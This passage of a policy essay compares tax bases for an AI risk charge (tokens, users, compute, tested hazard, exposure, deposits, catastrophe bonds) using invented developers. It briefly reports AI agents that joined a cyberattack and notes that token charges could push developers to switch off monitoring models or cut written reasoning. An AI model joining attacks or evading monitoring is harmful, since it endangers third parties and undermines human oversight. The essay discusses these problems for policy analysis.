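The risk per token was also much higher than in ordinary use. The models had instructions to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but a more capable model could do far more damage in the same position.

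Developers also use their own models for everyday work, and Stewart notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. A charge based on user numbers would count only the employees, even if each ran hundreds of agents, and a charge based on revenue would miss this work. Ansari says that the EU AI Act applies to internally used systems with only narrow exceptions, but that its duties for running them remain undeveloped.

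Officials could widen the base, though each version has a gap. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens or API use misses the development of new models and encourages companies to avoid the taxed service. Taxing purchases of data-center computing would cover training and inference, but companies could avoid the tax by building their own data centers. A tax on all data-center use, including the owner's, would close that gap. Faivre and Cen would charge it per unit because a company that uses its own computers doesn't pay a purchase price.

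### Charging for safety monitoring

After the first three incidents came to light, Anthropic eventually widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. If each had contained 20,000 tokens, a charge of $1 per million tokens would have added $184,000 to the cost of the review.

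Outside investigators would face the same problem. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A 10 percent token tax on the full value of those credits would have been about $40,000.

A charge on tokens would make routine monitoring more expensive. If a second model reads everything the first one writes, the number of chargeable tokens could roughly double, and the developer could almost halve its bill by switching the monitor off. Developers would also have a reason to make their models write out less of their reasoning. METR's investigators relied partly on the written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts to work out why the agents had joined the attack.

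An exemption for monitoring would encourage developers to relabel other work as monitoring. It would be simpler to charge only for the tokens a model writes, since a monitor reads a lot but may write only a short verdict. If it writes 200 tokens about a 20,000-token transcript, it adds 1 percent to the charge. However, the charge would also be very small for an agent that reads thousands of pages before taking one dangerous action. Charges on users or revenue avoid the problem because adding a monitor changes neither.

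### Copies that nobody can count

A developer can count use of the models it runs itself, but someone who steals a model's parameters won't report how often they run the copy. The developer's bill stays the same however much damage the thief does, so a charge on use gives the developer no extra reason to improve its security.

Officials could count some use of open-weight models. Röttger and colleagues would require companies that host these models to report how many users they have, as other AI companies would. They exclude people who run a model only for themselves, because they would hardly affect a count in the millions and requiring them to report would be impractical.

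That makes sense for political bias, where one person's use matters little. It makes much less sense for catastrophic misuse, because a single attacker could do enormous harm and has good reason to use a private computer with no monitoring. That computer could run a model with fairly recent capabilities. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were no more than about a year behind the frontier.

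Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and secure hardware that could verify how companies use them. This might reveal a company running its own models in a data center, but would be much less useful for finding someone running a model on a gaming computer. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and found that 15 rely on technology that companies already use commercially. But that finding applies only where the company cooperates and users have limited skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state that was running a model and wanted to evade the rules.

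A use charge could also encourage developers to publish their models. At 10 cents a user, a developer that hosts a model for 100 million people owes $10 million a year. If it published the parameters and stopped hosting the model, it would permanently give up control of the model, but it could owe nothing unless the law also charged it for other people's use.

### Should the charge fall on use or production?

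Faivre and Cen offer a rule that helps to separate these cases. They would charge downstream (close to the customer) when harm grows with use, and upstream when harm arises in production and is hard to reverse. They add that a downstream charge fits best when customers respond to higher prices and have less harmful alternatives.

Accidents involving hosted agents fit the downstream case fairly well. More work by agents creates more opportunities for accidents, and a higher price would encourage companies to use fewer agents or choose simpler software for easy tasks. The developer can also correct or withdraw a hosted model after an early accident, unless the accident is catastrophic.

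A charge based on usage fits deliberate misuse of a hosted model less well. Harm may grow with the number of users, but an extra 10 cents a year won't deter a terrorist. If a price increase drove away 5 percent of ordinary users and no attackers, the developer's bill would fall by 5 percent and the expected harm from misuse would stay the same. The charge would reduce misuse mainly by encouraging the developer to improve its safeguards, and it would do so only if better safeguards lowered the rate.

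An upstream charge is better suited to theft of a model and accidents during testing, because these risks exist before anyone buys access. It also suits the publication of a model's parameters, because the developer can't recall every copy. A government could require a payment when training ends and, if the developer publishes the parameters, a second payment to cover the expected harm from use that the government can't count.

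Without that further payment, a charge on hosted use could increase the risk. Customers might switch to an open-weight model with similar abilities, which they could run without paying the charge and without the developer's safeguards.

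## What changes when several bases are combined?

Each base misses something that another measures, so a government might do better by using more than one. An example with four invented developers, each with a single model, shows how much the choice of bases matters. Each model's hazard score is its result out of 100 on tests of dangerous abilities, with its safeguards off.

| Developer | Training compute | Hazard score | Users | Who can run the model |
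|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 80 | 1 billion | Customers, through A's servers |
| B | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 80 | None counted | Anyone, because B published the parameters |
| C | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 30 | 500 million | Customers, through C's servers |
| D | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 90 | None outside D | D's own staff |

Suppose the government sets the rate on each base so that it alone would raise $1 billion from the four developers. A real risk charge would have no revenue target, but a fixed total makes the bills easy to compare. The rate would be about $91 million per 10^26 FLOP, $3.6 million per point of hazard, or 67 cents per user.

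| Developer | Compute charge | Capability charge | User charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $455 million | $286 million | $667 million |
| B | $45 million | $286 million | $0 |
| C | $45 million | $107 million | $333 million |
| D | $455 million | $321 million | $0 |

Under the compute charge, B pays a tenth as much as A for a model that is just as capable of harm and that anyone can run without safeguards. B also pays the same as C, whose model is much less dangerous.

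The capability charge corrects both errors but introduces new ones. It charges A and B equally, although A can withdraw its model and B can't. It charges D the most, even though no outsider can use its model. Thieves might steal D's model, or its agents might do damage during internal work, but it is hard to believe that D imposes more risk than B.

The user charge is the worst of the three here. C pays a third of the total for the least dangerous model, while the two developers without countable users pay nothing.

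### Testing only above a compute threshold

The simplest combination uses compute to decide which models to test, then uses the test results to set the charge. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes a similar sequence in regulation, where developers above a compute threshold must assess their models' risks and the results determine their further duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and can't replace one another.

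The filter spares small developers the cost of testing, and large ones know before training that they will have to test. Heim and Koessler write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that heavy use of compute also indicates that a developer has the resources to comply.

If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, all four developers are tested and pay the amounts in the capability column. If it is 10^26, B and C owe nothing, A pays $471 million and D pays $529 million. Raising the threshold cuts B's bill from $286 million to zero, even though the threshold is meant only to save testers' time.

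The combination also makes the charge jump sharply at the threshold. At $3.6 million a point, a developer whose model scores 80 owes $286 million as soon as its training run crosses the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, identified four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or, with no extra training, let the model compute for longer when it answers.

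*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models later trained to benefit from long computation during use. That would cover B if its model reasons at length. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) favors counting the teacher models used for distillation, because counting only the final training run would let developers leave out much of the work. If B distilled its model from one that took 10^26 FLOP to train, counting the teacher would put B over the higher threshold too.

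A filter used for a charge should probably have an exception for models whose parameters will be published. Officials could test every such model above a low threshold before its developer publishes it, and a random sample of those below the threshold.

### Multiplying hazard by exposure

A multiplicative charge addresses the difference between A and D:

*charge = rate × hazard score × exposure*

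Exposure stands for how many people or agents could use the model's abilities to cause harm. Measuring it by the number of users would be a mistake, because the factors are multiplied together, so having zero users would make the whole bill zero and B and D would again owe nothing.

Officials could instead use an exposure index with a minimum. Suppose every model starts at 0.2, since thieves and the developer's own staff might misuse it. The index rises in proportion to the number of users and reaches 1 at a billion. A model whose parameters are published also gets a 1. C's index is then 0.6. The last column shows the results for a minimum of 0.4, with the index again reaching 1 at a billion users.

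| Developer | Hazard × users | Hazard × index, minimum 0.2 | Hazard × index, minimum 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $842 million | $408 million | $369 million |
| B | $0 | $408 million | $369 million |
| C | $158 million | $92 million | $97 million |
| D | $0 | $92 million | $166 million |

The middle version looks much more sensible than any single base. It also rewards hazard reductions more when they protect the public more. At its rate of $5.1 million per unit, A would save $51 million by removing 10 points of hazard, and D would save $10 million. Under the capability charge, each would save $36 million, even though A's improvement protects the public from many more potential attackers.

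But raising the minimum from 0.2 to 0.4 increases D's bill by 81 percent, and nobody has good data for choosing between the two. Underreporting also compounds, so a developer whose hazard score and exposure are each understated by 20 percent pays 36 percent less.

A worse problem in the table is that A already has an exposure index of 1, so it could publish its parameters at no extra charge. To prevent this, published parameters need a higher index than the most popular hosted model. If officials set it at 2, B owes $580 million and A owes $290 million. Developers would then look for arrangements just short of publication, such as sharing the parameters with thousands of "research partners" under contract, even though one leak could make the parameters as widely available as publishing them would.

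### A deposit before training

A government might most want to influence a developer before training, when hazard and exposure are unknown. It could collect a deposit based on planned compute, then adjust the amount after testing and again after release.

Suppose the deposits are the amounts in the compute column and the final charges are those for the index with a minimum of 0.2. D deposits $455 million and gets back $363 million when it keeps its model internal. B deposits $45 million and owes another $363 million if it publishes.

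B may not have the money by then. The government could forbid publication until B pays, and B would then owe $82 million for keeping the model to itself. The ban works only if B obeys. A larger deposit would be safer, but if it were set for a hazard score of 100 and an exposure of 1, every developer would have to deposit $510 million. At the 2024 price of about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, C's entire training run costs $35 million. C would probably give up, although its model turns out to be the least dangerous.

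A bank or insurer could guarantee the payment instead, as some do for mining companies that must restore the land they mine. The guarantor would have a reason to examine a developer closely before training, although it might refuse to guarantee anyone.

Under an ordinary capability charge, a developer gains from slow or inconclusive tests because it keeps its money in the meantime. A deposit removes that advantage because the government holds the money instead. If D pays 8 percent annual interest and waits nine months for its $363 million refund, the delay costs it $22 million. D would want quick tests, but also low scores, so the government should still choose the testers.

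The refund also rewards D for calling its model internal while thousands of its agents work on outside systems. Other events, not just formal releases, should therefore trigger further adjustments. If thieves stole D's model, its exposure would rise from 0.2 to 1 and D would owe another $367 million. This would give D a strong reason to improve security, which a user charge doesn't do, but also a strong reason to hide a theft.

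### Adding the logarithms of compute

Some combinations try to improve the measure of capability without testing the model. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, suggest an index for policymakers that covers both training compute, *C_tr*, and inference compute, *C_inf*:

*index = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)*

The weights *a* and *b* represent how much each kind of compute contributes to ability. Developers can substitute one kind for the other, and reinforcement learning has made the two harder to separate. In one project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model across a network anyone could join, inference used about four times as much compute as training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the index imperfect and don't propose it as a tax base.

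A charge proportional to the index would barely distinguish between the four developers. With logarithms to base 10, both weights at 1 and 10^15 operations per answer, A's index is 41.7 and B's is 40.7. A would pay 2.5 percent more than B for ten times the training compute. The government would have to undo the logarithm first, which gives

*charge = rate × C_tr^a × C_inf^b*

This charge is also multiplicative. With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, ten times as much training multiplies the bill by 3.2, and so does ten times as much computation per answer. A developer that shifted compute from training to answering would no longer escape the charge.

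However, a law would have to define what counts as one answer, because software could split an answer that takes 10^15 operations into 100 steps of 10^13 and combine the results. With *b* at 0.5, that would cut the charge tenfold for the same work. If the law used total inference over a year instead, the index would partly measure popularity.

Efficiency gains shrink this base too. If the training and inference compute needed for an ability both fall by two-thirds, the charge with these weights also falls by two-thirds. Caputo (2025) notes that tracking pre-training keeps regulatory burdens on big companies and away from users, and counting inference could lose that advantage. The right weights are also unknown, and estimating them would require tests of what models can do. If officials trust those tests, they might as well base the charge directly on the scores.

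### How existing laws combine criteria

The European Union and two US states already mix technical and commercial criteria, though only to decide whom their rules cover.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can designate other models, for example because of their reach |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Some duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
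| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | The same revenue threshold |

In Europe, a model needs to meet only one of the conditions in Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Besides the compute presumption, the article lets the Commission use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* gives examples of these criteria, including the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Annex XIII, as adopted in 2024, presumes high impact when a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

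All four invented models exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the European rules would presume that each has high-impact capabilities. D might not escape the rules by keeping its model private, since Andrš explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the AI Act may cover models that developers never release. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it.

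The Annex XIII criteria have no weights. The Commission makes an overall judgment, and a developer can ask it to reconsider. That can work for a yes-or-no decision, but a developer charged $400 million would want to know how much of that came from its training data and how much from its business users.

California and New York apply the heavier duties only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue criteria. B and C would fall outside both laws because they used too little compute. D would be a frontier developer, but if it were a start-up with no sales, it wouldn't be a large one. It then wouldn't have to report on the risks of internal use, which are the main risks it creates.

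New York's original text would have handled D better. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this text defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. D's run would cost about $350 million at 2024 prices, so D would have qualified without any customers. The original New York State Senate text also defined distillation, which the amended definitions don't mention.

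California's lawmakers acknowledged the gap that B falls into. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) says that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A charge would need the same qualities, but these considerations don't include whether the measure is proportional to harm.

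### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Research spending is one way to identify them. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a narrower financial test, a training cost of $100 million for one model, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

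A company's total research spending has some advantages over compute as a base. It includes failed experiments, internal models and the salaries of people who invent better methods. Companies often reinvest what they save on computing, so efficiency gains might erode this base more slowly. Tax authorities have experience auditing research spending because many governments subsidize it through tax credits. Companies that claim those credits want their research spending to look large, so officials could discourage underreporting by requiring the same figure for the charge.

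This seems to work well as a filter for finding A and D. If it were the base, a developer would be charged for every dollar it spent on safety research, and B would owe little if it had copied other companies' methods cheaply. Exempting safety research would bring back the problem of deciding which research makes models safer and which makes them more capable.

### The surcharge on globally important banks

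Bank regulators have combined several measures of danger into one requirement for more than a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on common rules, decided that banks whose failure would damage the world economy should have more capital, which is money from a bank's owners that can absorb losses. The bank keeps this extra capital instead of paying it to the government, but the surcharge still makes it more expensive for a bank to be dangerous to others.

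The Basel Committee scores each bank in five equally weighted categories: its size, its links to other financial firms, its cross-border activity, its complexity, and how hard its services would be to replace. The score in each category is the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, in hundredths of a percent.

Suppose a bank has 4 percent of the total in two categories and 2 percent in the other three. Its overall score is 280. Scores from 130 to 229 carry a surcharge of 1 percent of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are), and scores from 230 to 329 carry 1.5 percent. With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs an extra $15 billion of capital. If it lowers its score to 229, it needs only an extra $10 billion.

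Much of the data describes the bank on the last day of its financial year, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days. In a working paper for the European Central Bank, Behn and colleagues (2019) found that systemically important banks reduce several activities at year-end, which lowers their capital requirements. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain or could adjust their balance sheets more easily. In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed averaging most of the measures over the year.

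An AI charge should use averages from the start for any measure that can fall. A developer could suspend free accounts on the last day of December and restore them in January, but it can't temporarily reduce the compute that went into a finished model.

However, the bank formula would be a poor model for combining the three AI bases. If the government averaged each developer's shares of total compute, hazard and users, A would pay $469 million, D $259 million, C $162 million and B $110 million. B would pay less than C because its low compute and lack of counted users would offset its high hazard score. Adding measures makes sense if each contributes separately to the harm. But B's model is dangerous because it combines high ability with unrestricted access, and a weighted average doesn't account for that combination.

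### Experts' estimates for each developer

The government could also ask experts to judge the whole risk and let them choose which measures to use. Trout mentions the possibility of individualized fees, so the expert survey could ask about each developer and not just each level of compute. Experts could then consider B's published parameters, D's security and A's safeguards without a formula.

The bill would then depend on tiny differences in probability. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, an estimated chance of 0.02 percent a year means a charge of $200 million, and 0.05 percent means $500 million. An expert might sincerely raise their estimate from 0.02 to 0.05 percent after reading one worrying paper. Experts would also know least about D, because outsiders can't use its model.

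The developers could lower all their bills by agreeing to give one another low estimates, even if the agency ignored each developer's answer about itself. With only four developers, such an agreement might last a long time. Independent experts could outvote the developers, but many of the best-informed people work for developers or hope to.

### Catastrophe bond prices

Investors lose their own money when they misjudge a risk, which gives them a reason to be careful. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose using this incentive through catastrophe bonds. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bonds and keep investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a regular coupon. If a defined AI disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it.

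Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and demand an additional four to six times that as compensation for uncertainty, which would make the coupon 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their bonds could cover $350 million to $500 million of damage. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required the bonds and investors gained confidence.

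A mandatory coupon would be an advance payment for risk, though it would go to investors. It would cover only a small part of the harm, since even $5 billion is far less than the cost of a serious pandemic. The government might therefore use the bond price to set a larger charge of its own, a step beyond what Reti and Weil propose.

The bonds' price would be hard to interpret because the coupon compensates investors for more than the expected loss. If the coupon is 12 percent and the expected loss is 2 percent, a government that treated the coupon as the probability of disaster would charge six times as much as it should. The extra compensation also changes with investors' mood. Reti and Weil point out that an AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall, so investors would lose money on the bonds at a particularly bad time. They might demand more compensation for that risk after a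 volatile month in the stock market, even if no model had become more dangerous.

Investors also have no reason to care how bad a disaster is once they have lost their whole investment. A bond that pays out in full at $500 million of damage gives no information about whether the likely disaster would cost $1 billion or $10 trillion. It gives no information about extinction either, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

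A developer could also manipulate the price fairly cheaply. Suppose it has issued $100 million of bonds and owes the government $40 million for each percentage point of their coupon. If a friendly investor accepts 8 percent instead of 12, the investor gives up $4 million a year and the developer's charge falls by $160 million. The government would need a market with many independent buyers before it could rely on the price.

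The bonds would still require technical measurement. Reti and Weil would add a surcharge to each coupon based on an independent index of the developer's safety practices, which would draw on capability evaluations and audits. Someone also has to define what counts as a disaster. A trigger based on court-awarded damages is accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources, is faster but may not indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on losses across the industry avoids arguments over whose model was responsible, but it weakens each developer's incentive to be careful.

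### Excess profits

An excess-profit tax avoids most of these questions. The government sets a normal rate of return and taxes profits above it. If A has invested $60 billion and earns $10 billion a year, and the normal return is 10 percent, its excess profit is $4 billion. A 25 percent tax on that excess raises the whole $1 billion from A.

Faivre and Cen think such taxes have the advantage of reaching the companies that gain most from large models. But B gives its model away and D sells nothing, so neither would owe anything if it had no other profitable business. A developer that spent all its income on larger models might also owe nothing.

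The tax at least treats safety work no worse than other work. If A spends another $100 million on safety, its profit falls by $100 million and its tax falls by $25 million. But A would save the same $25 million in tax by spending the money on a more dangerous model, so the tax gives it no reason to prefer safety.

Faivre and Cen also discuss lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks. A 30 percent discount would give A a large incentive, worth $300 million, but would give B and D none because they owe no tax. Officials would again need trustworthy tests, and Faivre and Cen warn that companies might learn to pass them without reducing the underlying risk much.
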